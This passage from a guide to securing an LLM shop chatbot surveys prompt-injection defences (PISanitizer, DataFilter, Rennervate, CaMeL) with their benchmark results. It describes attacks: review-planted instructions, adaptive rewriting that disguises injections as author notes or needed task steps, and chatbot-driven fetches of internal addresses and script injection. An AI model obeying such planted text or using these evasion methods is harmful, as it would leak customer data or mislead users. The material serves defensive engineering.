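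2. The software records how much attention the model paid to each token of the document while producing its own. The model consists of many layers, each with several attention heads that calculate separate weights. PISanitizer averages the heads within each layer and keeps the highest of these averages, because only some layers respond strongly to an instruction.
3. It smooths the scores along the text, looks for peaks and merges any that are less than ten tokens apart. An injected instruction is usually an unbroken run of words, so its tokens should score highly together.
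4. It deletes the group of tokens with the highest score if that score is above a threshold.
5. It repeats the process up to five times, in case the document contains several instructions.

Written as a formula, the score of each token before smoothing is:

```text
score(token) = max over layers [ average over heads of attention paid to token ]
```

The application's main model then receives what is left of the document. Geng and colleagues argue that attackers face a dilemma, because the more strongly a sentence compels a model to obey, the more attention it attracts and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it. PISanitizer doesn't use the user's question when scoring, so a sentence doesn't score highly just because it contains the answer.

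Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on research papers, government reports, news, code and other long texts from LongBench, a public benchmark. Six kinds of attack on a Llama model succeeded between 27% and 100% of the time without a defence, and at most 4% of the time with PISanitizer. The model did its ordinary tasks equally well with or without the tool, which deleted less than one token per clean document on average.

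On attacked documents, PISanitizer found about 90% of the injected tokens, but about a fifth of the tokens it deleted were not part of the injection. These mistaken deletions affected program code most. The model's score for predicting the next line was 0.42 on clean code and between 0.35 and 0.40 on code that PISanitizer had cleaned after an attack. Cleaning a document of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

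The shop can avoid this delay when answering customers. PISanitizer doesn't use the customer's question, so the server can clean each review once, when somebody posts it, and store the result.

### DataFilter: training a model to copy the rest

Wang and colleagues trained DataFilter, a language model, to copy a text and leave out any injected instructions. It can't omit every command, because some contain information the user needs. For example, a customer who asks how to clean a kettle needs to see a reviewer's advice to "Descale it every month with vinegar."

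DataFilter receives the user's request along with the text to be filtered, and learns to keep whatever is relevant to the request. An early version that did not receive the request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, but only by discarding anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues started with about 19,000 public examples, each consisting of a request and some data to work on. They kept a clean copy of each and made three attacked copies by inserting a request from another example into the data. In 60% of the attacked copies the insertion came somewhere in the middle, and in the rest it came at the beginning or the end. They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B model to reproduce the data without the insertion:

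```text
loss = −log p(clean data | request, received data)
```

Early versions of the model sometimes invented an ending for the text after leaving out an attack. Wang and colleagues corrected this by cutting some of the training texts short, so that the model learned to stop where its source stopped. The model also sometimes repeated the text endlessly, which they fixed by giving it a special token to mark the end of the data.

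They found that filtering a whole JSON text could break its syntax, so their software filters each field separately and then puts the JSON back together. The shop should do the same with a review that comes with a rating and a product code.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the main model, the strongest attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defence. With DataFilter, it never succeeded, and no other attack succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 79.4% of its tasks with the filter and 81.4% without it. Averaged over several benchmarks, the filter reduced attack success from more than 40% to about 2% and usefulness by about 1%. Wang and colleagues estimated that it added under 0.6 seconds and less than a twentieth of a US cent per task.

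Because the filter needs the customer's question, it has to run again for every answer. It also writes the cleaned text itself, so an attacker might get it to add words. The shop can check for this with ordinary code that confirms the output is the original review with parts removed and nothing added.

### Other ways to clean a text

Before tools like these, researchers tried to disrupt any attack in a text by changing the whole text. In paraphrasing, a second model rewords it. In retokenising, software splits words into smaller tokens than usual, so that the model receives an attack phrase in unfamiliar pieces. Datamarking may work partly for the same reason, according to Google's tests. Geng and colleagues say that paraphrasing and retokenising have limited effect. A good paraphrase preserves the meaning of a sentence, even a malicious one. Datta and colleagues add that the rewriting model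 often carries out the injected task while it rewrites.

Their own tool, SONAR, avoids this by using a model that can't write anything. The model takes two sentences and estimates whether one supports or contradicts the other. SONAR compares the sentences of a document with the user's request and with each other, then deletes those that don't fit, along with closely related sentences. Datta and colleagues report that SONAR reduced attack success to nearly zero.

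*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes Rennervate, a tool that uses attention as PISanitizer does, but measures it in the main model as that model begins its real answer. Rennervate records the attention from up to 32 answer tokens to each token of the document. A small classifier then labels every document token as clean or injected. Rennervate smooths these labels over five tokens, treats a run of more than five injected tokens as an attack, and deletes the tokens labelled as injected.

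Zhong and colleagues trained the classifier on 100,000 examples in which they had marked the injected words. On five open models, Rennervate reduced attack success rates from 61–86% to at most 0.2%. It falsely flagged 0.5–2.4% of clean texts.

Rennervate performed worse on tasks that were not in its training data. On one combination of tasks, it falsely flagged 21.5% of clean texts for one of the models. Its cleaning also badly damaged the models' performance on grammar correction. A judge preferred the answer based on the cleaned text to the one based on the original only 2% to 17% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. One wrongly deleted word can spoil a grammar correction, and Rennervate often left behind material from the injected task.

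Rennervate needs access to the main model's attention, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Zhong and colleagues suggest running it with a small open model on the customer's own machine and sending the cleaned text to the hosted model.

### When the attacker adapts to the filter

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the filter. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against the published defences they tested, they broke most of them.

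The PISanitizer, DataFilter and Rennervate papers all test their own defences against adaptive attacks. One attack on PISanitizer told the small model to disregard its order to obey the document. This failed because a model that follows such an instruction still attends to it. Handwritten attacks that addressed DataFilter directly also failed almost every time. But a powerful automated attack succeeded in 83% of cases on AgentDojo with DataFilter in place, compared with 94% with Prompt Guard and 100% with no defence. Wang and colleagues observed that successful attacks might present the malicious request as a necessary step in the user's task. DataFilter is vulnerable to this because it is trained to keep whatever seems relevant to the task.

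*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later compared many defences under the same conditions. In its adaptive attack, a language model rewrites the malicious text in various styles, for instance as a note from the document's author. It makes the next version less conspicuous if the defence blocks the current one, or more insistent if the main model doesn't follow it. The attacker needs no access to the parameters of the defence or the main model. Without a defence, this attack succeeded 99% of the time on average over 13 sets of tasks.

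| Sanitiser | Fixed attacks, no defence | Fixed attacks, with sanitiser | Developers' adaptive attacks | Adaptive attack in PIArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISanitizer | 27% to 100% | At most 4% | At most 4% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Over 40% on average | About 2% on average | At most 1% by hand, 83% automated | 58% |
| Rennervate | 61% to 86% | At most 0.2% | At most 19% | Not tested |

PIArena comes from the same laboratory as PISanitizer, so it is not an independent test of it. But the laboratory had no reason to exaggerate its own tool's weakness, which makes the 86% more convincing. The earlier adaptive attacks on PISanitizer were mostly attempts to hide or disable a recognisable command. A sentence that resembles an ordinary note probably attracts less attention when the small model scans for commands, but still influences the main model's answer.

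DataFilter's average of 58% also covers a wide range of results. On the seven sets with short texts, the attack succeeded between 65% and 98% of the time. It succeeded less often on most of the sets with long texts, but there DataFilter also seems to have removed material the model needed. When the model had to find the right passage among 30, its score fell from 100% to 34% even without an attack. Reviews are short, so the short-text figures are the better guide for the shop.

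Even fixed attacks succeeded 22% to 37% of the time in PIArena, more often than in DataFilter's original tests. PIArena's malicious requests were more realistic, such as adding a phishing link, recommending a product or telling the user that a service had failed. These fit into an answer more naturally than an order to print a fixed word. Rennervate's results look good so far, but they may not hold up, since PISanitizer's also looked good before this comparison.

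### A million messages a day

A filter that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all messages are innocent. Suppose a large service receives a million messages a day, 100 of them malicious. Its filter detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

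Fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages is an attack. Detecting every attack would hardly change this, because it would add only one correct alarm and the 9,999 false ones would remain. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the filter flagged only 0.01% of innocent messages, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and half of its alarms would be real.

The filter also misses 1% of attacks, which is one of the 100 each day on average. If the attempts are independent, at least one gets through on about 63% of days. The service could therefore reject nearly ten thousand innocent messages in a day and still probably let an attack through.

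Real detectors can do much worse. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on text that tools return to AI agents. The text came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark that imitates customer service at a shop and an airline. Both come with the correct tool calls for each task, so Liu could run the calls without a model and collect results known to be harmless. The detectors flagged between none and more than 90% of these results. One, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message that only confirmed a new password.

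False alarms add up when a task needs several tool results. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless results in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. If the shop's chatbot uses five reviews for an answer and its filter wrongly flags 1% of reviews, about 5% of answers will lose at least one review.

Liu then inserted attacks. In τ-bench, Liu put them in product names, which marketplace sellers can often write themselves. To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. The table shows how many attacks some of the detectors caught in the two benchmarks and in BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code.

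| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |

A developer who chose PIGuard for its result on BIPIA would have almost no protection in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete texts from BIPIA. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the words didn't help when they appeared in a different kind of text. Horizon-Labs, the best detector in both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks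 in the training data that could be checked.

The shop should therefore test a detector on its own product records and reviews before using it. It has plenty of harmless ones, so it can easily measure the false-alarm rate, but it needs a large sample. For example, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless tool results in the two benchmarks. If those results were a random sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.16%, or 1,600 false alarms per million harmless messages.

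Formatting also affects how often a filter raises false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's results and left only the values, PIGuard's false alarms at its normal threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. The shop can get the same benefit by filtering a review's text before putting it into JSON.

All of Liu's attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, so an attacker who adapted to a detector would probably get past it more often than the table suggests.

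### What filters are good for

A shop still has reason to use a filter that fails against a determined attacker, because, like a trained defence, it will probably stop most people who post a single review and never see the chatbot's reply. Models need this protection even against such simple attempts. In PIArena, malicious requests with no special disguise succeeded between 31% and 92% of the time against six well-known commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on short question-answering tasks. In the main comparison with a small open model, PISanitizer reduced the success rate of such requests from 56% to 11%.

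An attack that gets past the filter can still fail, because the main model may ignore it. *PIDS-Bench* and Liu's study count only whether attacks get past the detector. But developers can't find the combined risk by multiplying the filter's failure rate by the main model's, because a patient attacker will look for a text that gets past both.

Filters also produce alerts, which are more useful when staff review accounts instead of single messages. Suppose the million messages come from 100,000 customers who send ten each in a day, and the 100 malicious ones come from ten of those customers. An innocent customer has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of triggering three or more false alarms that day, so about eleven innocent customers would do so. All ten attackers would almost certainly trigger at least three alerts. If staff reviewed only accounts with three or more alerts, they would check about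 21 accounts a day instead of 10,098 messages, and nearly half of those accounts would belong to attackers. In practice, the list would be longer because false alarms tend to repeat for the same people, such as a customer who often pastes program code.

Making many attempts also takes an attacker more effort and risks discovery each time, so the shop should avoid giving feedback that reduces the number needed. If it tells a reviewer exactly which sentence triggered the filter, an honest person can correct a mistake, but an attacker can use the same information to get past the filter. The shop can instead say that a moderator will look at the review. This works well for reviews because they don't need to appear at once, whereas a customer waiting in the chat window will notice the delay.

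Filters are more dependable when developers can specify exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine combinations of defences, aimed at extracting secrets from a model's prompt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The shop could use the same method to block any reply that contains a staff password or an unreleased discount code, but it has no list of all the false or misleading answers that a malicious review might cause.

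## What can still go wrong when the prompt is locked and the input is clean?

Even if the shop has adopted every safeguard described so far, customers and reviewers can still write sentences that steer the model. The shop can't prevent this, but it can limit what the model's output can cause.

### Four ways past the safeguards

A customer can still ask the chatbot for something it shouldn't agree to. A message claiming that the manager has agreed to sell the kettle at half price contains no suspicious characters and correctly arrives under the user role. If the chatbot agrees, the customer can take a screenshot of the shop's own assistant making the promise. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "screenshot attack" for getting a company's chatbot to say something embarrassing. A classifier that rejects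 off-topic messages helps only a little, because it classifies each message as a whole and a customer can combine a question about the kettle with an unrelated request.

A reviewer can also write an instruction in plain English, such as the sentence telling the chatbot to alert the staff to an emergency. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* advises developers to assume that everyone who has ever had write access to the data can communicate directly with the model.

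The chatbot may reveal its system prompt. Server-side construction stops customers from changing the prompt, but the prompt is still part of the model's input, so the model can repeat it in a reply. A filter can block exact copies but would miss a translation or a summary. The shop should therefore write the prompt as if customers will read it. It should leave out staff discount codes and use ordinary code to enforce any rule that protects money. Even a prompt without secrets helps an attacker if it leaks, because it reveals the names of the tools and the exact wording of the rules.

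Finally, another program may act on what the model writes. For example, a web page may display the reply, a database may run a query the model wrote, or a tool may fetch an address the model supplied. If that program uses the model's output without checking it, a customer who steers the model can exploit long-known web vulnerabilities without accessing that program directly.

### Old web flaws reached through a model

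In an August 2026 study, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian traced eight kinds of web flaw that attackers could reach this way. They found public examples of five and constructed the other three by analogy.

In one public example that closely resembles the shop, a chatbot took an order number from a customer's message and passed it to a lookup function that never checked whether the order belonged to that customer. Every order number was the same prefix followed by six digits, so there were only a million possibilities, and nothing limited how many a person could try. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and delivery details. This required no prompt injection, because the model was working as its developers had built it to.

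In another example, the chat page of the Chinese company DeepSeek ran a script from the model's reply. The attacker had sent the script in encoded form and asked the model to decode it, so a filter looking for scripts in the input would have found nothing. The script could read the token that kept the user logged in. If the shop's staff read past conversations in a dashboard with the same flaw, a customer's script could run in a staff member's browser.

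For their experiment, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a chatbot that answers questions about concerts. Its one tool fetched any web address the model supplied. The tool ran on the server, so it could also reach an administrative service that outsiders could not. In four direct attacks, a customer asked the chatbot to fetch an internal address:

- to find out whether a program was listening there
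- to read private user records
- to change data, for example by deleting a user
- to change data through an address that returns an empty reply.

In the indirect attack, someone planted an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent customer then asked what people thought of the concert.

They tested seven models, with ten trials of each attack. They also wrote a strict system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table shows how many of the ten trials succeeded.

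| Model | Probe | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
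| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the strict prompt, all four direct attacks failed on every model. Successful attacks through the planted review fell from five to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama.

The strict prompt may not have caused Llama's change. For that test, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also changed the attack, adding text to the planted review that presented the private address as a new entry on the permitted list. The ten trials also took place in one conversation, where each answer could influence the next. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave long refusals at the start and nearly one-word refusals by the end. Each figure is therefore closer to one observation than to ten.

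The Llama result still shows the weakness of a rule that exists only in the prompt. The prompt listed the permitted addresses for the model to apply, and a stranger's review could apparently change that list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event name, which the server checks before building the address itself. A network rule can also stop the tool from reaching internal services, whatever the model requests.

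### Limits that the server enforces

The shop can design its notification tool in the same way:

```python
REASONS = ["order problem", "complaint", "safety concern"]

def notify_staff(reason, session):
    if reason not in REASONS:
        raise InvalidReason()
    send(channel=SUPPORT_CHANNEL,
         customer=session.customer,
         conversation=session.conversation_id,
         reason=reason)
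```

The model chooses only the reason for the alert. The server fills in the channel, the customer and the conversation, so no wording can redirect the alert or add a link to it. This would have prevented the notification tool's misuse in the plugin study. An order lookup needs the same protection, so the server should take the account from the customer's login and search only that account. The model can then submit any order number, but the database returns only this customer's orders.

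The model's output also needs checking before anything uses it, and the right check depends on where the output goes. For a web page, the server should escape HTML, allow links only to the shop's own site, and block images from other sites. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the reply, and the image's address can carry a customer's details to an attacker. For a database, parameterised queries are not enough if the model writes the query itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only account, a list of permitted tables, and a parser that rejects destructive commands. The shop can avoid the problem by letting the model choose from a few queries written by the shop's developer.

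Fixed arguments don't stop the malicious review from causing a false alarm, since "safety concern" is a valid reason. To prevent that, the shop has to reduce the model's privileges. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The model should have no more power than the least trusted author of any text in its prompt. A reviewer has no right to alert the staff, so a model processing reviews shouldn't have the alert tool.

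At present, `handle_chat` gives the model the reviews and the tool in the same call. The shop can divide the work:

```python
action = call_model(MODEL, action_rules + customer_messages,
                    tools=[notify_staff])
answer = call_model(MODEL, answer_rules + customer_messages + reviews,
                    tools=[])
```

The action call decides whether to alert the staff, using only what the customer has written. The answer call processes the reviews but can only write a reply.

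The conversation history can undo this division. `handle_chat` saves the retrieved passages along with the chatbot's replies, and a reply may repeat a sentence from a malicious review. If the next action call included that history, the reviewer's words would reach a model with a tool. The action call therefore has to leave out earlier replies as well as reviews. But then, if a customer answers "Yes, please" to the chatbot's offer to contact the staff, the action call will contain the answer without the offer. A button for talking to a person solves this without involving a model.

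Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a person approve each risky action that can wait, such as a refund, although tired staff may approve requests they shouldn't.

### Six designs

Dividing one call into two is a simple case of restricting what a model can do after outside text reaches it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that do this for applications that use tools.

| Design | How it works | In the shop | What an attacker can still influence |
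|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never processes the results | The model picks "show latest order" and the page displays it | Which listed action runs |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it processes outside text | It plans to search the reviews and answer, so a review can't add an alert | The values passed to the planned calls |
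| Map-reduce | A separate call processes each document and returns a restricted result, and another step combines the results | Code counts how many reviewers found the kettle easy to clean | One review's contribution |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model processes outside text without tools | The privileged model never receives the words of a review | The text that the quarantined model returns |
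| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | The program searches the reviews and displays a summary | The contents of the summary |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | A customer who demands a discount receives a description of current offers | What the software looks up |

Map-reduce suits reviews best. The server sends each review to the model separately, accepts only `easy`, `hard` or `not mentioned`, and counts the answers. If 31 of 40 reviewers found the kettle easy to clean, a malicious review can change the count by only one, just as an ordinary dishonest review could. But the count leaves out the details in the reviews, so a customer who asks how to clean the kettle won't see a reviewer's advice about vinegar.

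Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for their designs through ten case studies but don't measure security or usefulness. The best evidence comes from CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025 and other teams have since tested. It combines the dual-model design with a program written in advance.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL gives the user's request to a privileged model, which writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For a question about the kettle, the program might be:

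```python
reviews = search_reviews("kettle")
answer = quarantined_model("Do buyers find it easy to clean?", reviews)
reply_to_customer(answer)
```

The privileged model finishes writing the program before any reviews are retrieved. An interpreter then runs it and calls the tools. The quarantined model processes the reviews, but it has no tools and can only return a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change the value of a variable but can't send instructions back to the privileged model. The review about an emergency might appear in `answer`, but no line of the program calls the notification tool.

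An attacker can do harm by changing only a value. If the program sends an email to an address that the quarantined model found in a document, an attacker can supply that address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. For example, a policy can block private data from being sent to anyone without permission to read it.

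Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition is true, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL labels the variable only when it changes. The researchers built an agent on a small programming language that closes such gaps and proved its guarantees with a proof checker.

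### The price in unfinished tasks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with nine other defences against an adaptive attack. A language model revised the malicious text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The tasks came from the banking, workplace messaging and travel parts of AgentDojo. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and how many tasks each model completed without an attack.

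| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 16.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it lowered each model's task completion rate by between 25 and 51 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that loss would outweigh the added protection in most applications, since the attack rarely worked even without CaMeL. CaMeL could still make sense where one wrong payment would be a disaster.

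Progent, which limits tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request, held the same attack to a success rate of at most 7.7% and lowered task completion by only 4 to 11 points. But on a set of more open-ended tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. Ma and colleagues didn't report CaMeL's results on those tasks.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because it plans in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it without any security policies, on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, when the program could no longer change. The drop averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest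 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models get better at planning.

Security policies can also block legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the policies on, every attack failed, but each model completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them. One task asks the assistant to pay a bill described in a file. The amount and recipient come from that file, so a policy that refuses untrusted payment details blocks a genuine bill as well as a forged one.

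Without the policies, a few attacks succeeded. In two cases, the user had asked the assistant to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The privileged model finished writing its program before the file was opened, as CaMeL requires, but the program could call whichever tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file controlled what it did.

Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in requests that let outside text determine the action. AgentDojo's standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded 43% of the time when the user had specified everything, 64% when some details came from outside text, and 88% when the action itself did. The last figure comes from only 24 cases. A shop's chatbot can avoid such requests because its developer knows in advance that it will search, answer and occasionally alert the staff. The developer can write those steps as ordinary code, as in the two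 calls above, instead of having a model plan them. CaMeL's drawbacks mainly affect general-purpose assistants, whose developers can't know what users will ask for.

### When a safe design is copied or connected

CaMeL's protection can fail where one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill et al. built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. A malicious instruction in the database couldn't change the plans of the agent that read it. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

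Their remedy works like a parameterised query. One agent sends another a fixed instruction and a separate set of values, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the new arrangement. Shumailov, who helped create CaMeL, also worked on this study. The shop would face the same problem if its chatbot passed a summary of reviews to a second assistant that can issue refunds.

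Partial copies of CaMeL may not work either. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a control based on CaMeL's principle, for agents that run shell commands, made almost no difference to attack success, but it limits that conclusion to its own adaptation. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped 54.8% of 126 attack scenarios and completed 77.0% of tasks. The study's own tool, which enforces rules in the operating system, stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. Both protection rates are far below those in AgentDojo, so a developer can't assume that a low attack success rate will carry over to a different set of tools.

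The quality of the policies matters too. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a system of constrained agents allowed no successful adaptive attacks in AgentDojo, but the researchers had given it ideal policies for each task. A shop whose assistant has one tool can come close to an ideal policy, but a company whose assistant handles email, payments and files would find that much harder.

### The false summary

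The table applies these safeguards to the shop. The last column assumes a plan written in advance, whether by CaMeL or by the developer.

| What goes wrong | Fixed arguments | Checked output | Reduced privileges | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer sees someone else's order | Stops it | No effect | Stops it if the tool has only the customer's rights | No effect without a policy |
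| An alert goes to the wrong channel | Stops it | Stops it if the check covers the channel | Stops it if a review is the cause | No effect without a policy |
| A review causes a false alert | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| A customer causes a false alert | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A reply runs a script | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| The chatbot reveals its system prompt | No effect | Stops exact copies | No effect | No effect |
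| The chatbot promises a discount | Protects the real price | May catch it | No effect | No effect |
| A review leads to a false summary | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The server can't verify that a customer who reports an emergency is being honest, but it can limit each account to a few alerts a day. Similarly, if the checkout takes prices only from the shop's database, a chatbot's promise of a half-price kettle won't automatically change what the customer is charged. The shop will still have an unhappy customer and perhaps a legal dispute.

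The false summary is harder to contain. Suppose a review leads the chatbot to say that buyers find the kettle's lid unsafe, when only one person has written this and it isn't true. The reply contains no script, secret or forbidden link, it calls no tool, and the program ran as planned.

Garby and colleagues met a similar limit in their own agent. It resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, and in both of those the user had asked it to make a payment described in a file that the attacker had replaced. To stop the payment, the agent would have had to judge that the file's contents were suspicious, which it could not do from a record of where the text came from. The researchers point out that evaluations of other systems, including CaMeL's own, ended with similar cases.

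The shop can reduce the damage by counting reviews separately, so that one person's claim about the lid appears as one report out of forty. It can also show the relevant reviews beside the summary, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that this takes effort to check and may not reveal what the summary has unfairly left out. If the reviewer lied about the lid, the original review will also mislead customers who read it. Accepting reviews only from people who bought the kettle would make such lies more expensive to post.

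## Does server-side construction make an application more reliable?

Customers can get a false answer even if nobody has lied in a review, because the shop's own prompt may have an empty slot, a missing rule or two instructions that contradict each other. Building the prompt on the server gives developers one place to prevent and correct such faults. The argument that this makes applications more reliable rests mostly on engineering reasoning, and the evidence for it is indirect. Researchers have examined prompts in real software and measured how models react to formatting, but these studies don't compare the same application with its prompt built on the server and in the browser.

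### Slots that fail loudly

Suppose the support template has a slot for a number from the shop's settings:

```text
Customers can return unused goods within {returns_days} days.
```

If a developer renames the setting to `return_days` but forgets to update the template, many template engines, including Jinja2 with its default settings, will leave the slot blank. The model then receives "within days" and may make up a plausible number. No program reports an error, and the answer looks normal.

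Such faults can be hard to trace. *LIDL* (2026), which presents a tool for locating defects in software built on language models, describes a case where the symptoms suggested a fault in the code that chose between agents, but the cause was a missing prompt template.

The server can instead refuse to fill a template unless every slot has a suitable value:

```python
SLOTS = {
    "style":        list(STYLES.values()),
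    "returns_days": range(14, 91),
}

def fill(template, values):
    if not (template.slots == values.keys() == SLOTS.keys()):
        raise SlotMismatch()
    for name, value in values.items():
        if value not in SLOTS[name]:
            raise BadValue(name)
    return template.insert(values)
```

This code rejects a missing, extra or misspelt slot, and a returns period that is 3 days or arrives as text instead of a number. The server can compare the slot names when it starts, so the developer finds a misspelling before it affects a customer. If a slot is allowed to be empty, the code should insert a sentence such as "No reviews found" so that the model doesn't receive a heading with nothing under it.

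Types don't help when two slots accept free text, because a program could swap a review and a question without raising an error. Clear slot names make that mistake less likely. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) examined 2,163 templates from open-source applications and found that "text" was the second most common slot name and that "input" was also common.

### A token budget

A long conversation can push the developer's instructions out of the prompt. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that loses an early instruction not to change a database's structure, then suggests changing it. The paper's list of defects comes from research papers and vendors' guidelines, so it doesn't show how often each one occurs.

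The server can prevent this with rules set in advance for what to drop. Suppose the shop limits each request to 8,000 tokens, including the reply. Many models accept far more, but the shop pays for every token. The customer has had ten exchanges of about 500 tokens each with the chatbot, and the search for the latest question returns eight passages of 400 tokens each. `handle_chat` also saved the passages from earlier searches, but the server can leave those out because it searches again for each question.

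| Component | Tokens if the server sends everything | Tokens with a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Space for the reply | 800 | 800 |
| System prompt | 900 | 900 |
| Tool description | 150 | 150 |
| Role markers and a safety margin | 150 | 150 |
| Latest message | 200 | 200 |
| Passages | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| Conversation history | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 10,400 | 7,600 |

The full prompt is 2,400 tokens too long. A program that cut the oldest text first would delete the whole system prompt, the tool description and more than two exchanges. With a budget, the server first sets aside 2,200 tokens for the top five rows, which it never cuts. It then allows up to 2,400 tokens for passages, enough for the best six. That leaves 3,400 tokens for the history, so the server keeps the latest six exchanges and drops the older four.

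The server should drop whole exchanges, since half an answer may mislead the model, and keep each tool call with its result. It should count tokens with the model's own tokeniser. If the customer's message is itself too long, the server should request a shorter one before calling the model, because silently cutting the message could remove the question.

Some applications summarise old messages instead of dropping them, as Tian and colleagues suggest. A summary of a customer's words should stay out of the system prompt for the same reason the words themselves should. Summarising can also lose the system prompt, and Pydantic lists both summarising and chat pages among the sources of histories without a system prompt.

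Even when instructions stay in the prompt, their position can affect how well a model follows them. Mao and colleagues tested templates that ask a model to answer a question from a long text, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer followed the developer's instructions. Moving the instructions from before the text to after it raised the average rating from 3.72 to 4.63 for a Llama 3 model and from 4.26 to 4.60 for GPT-4o. The difference was larger for longer texts. Newer models may be less sensitive to position, so a developer should test the effect before rearranging a template.

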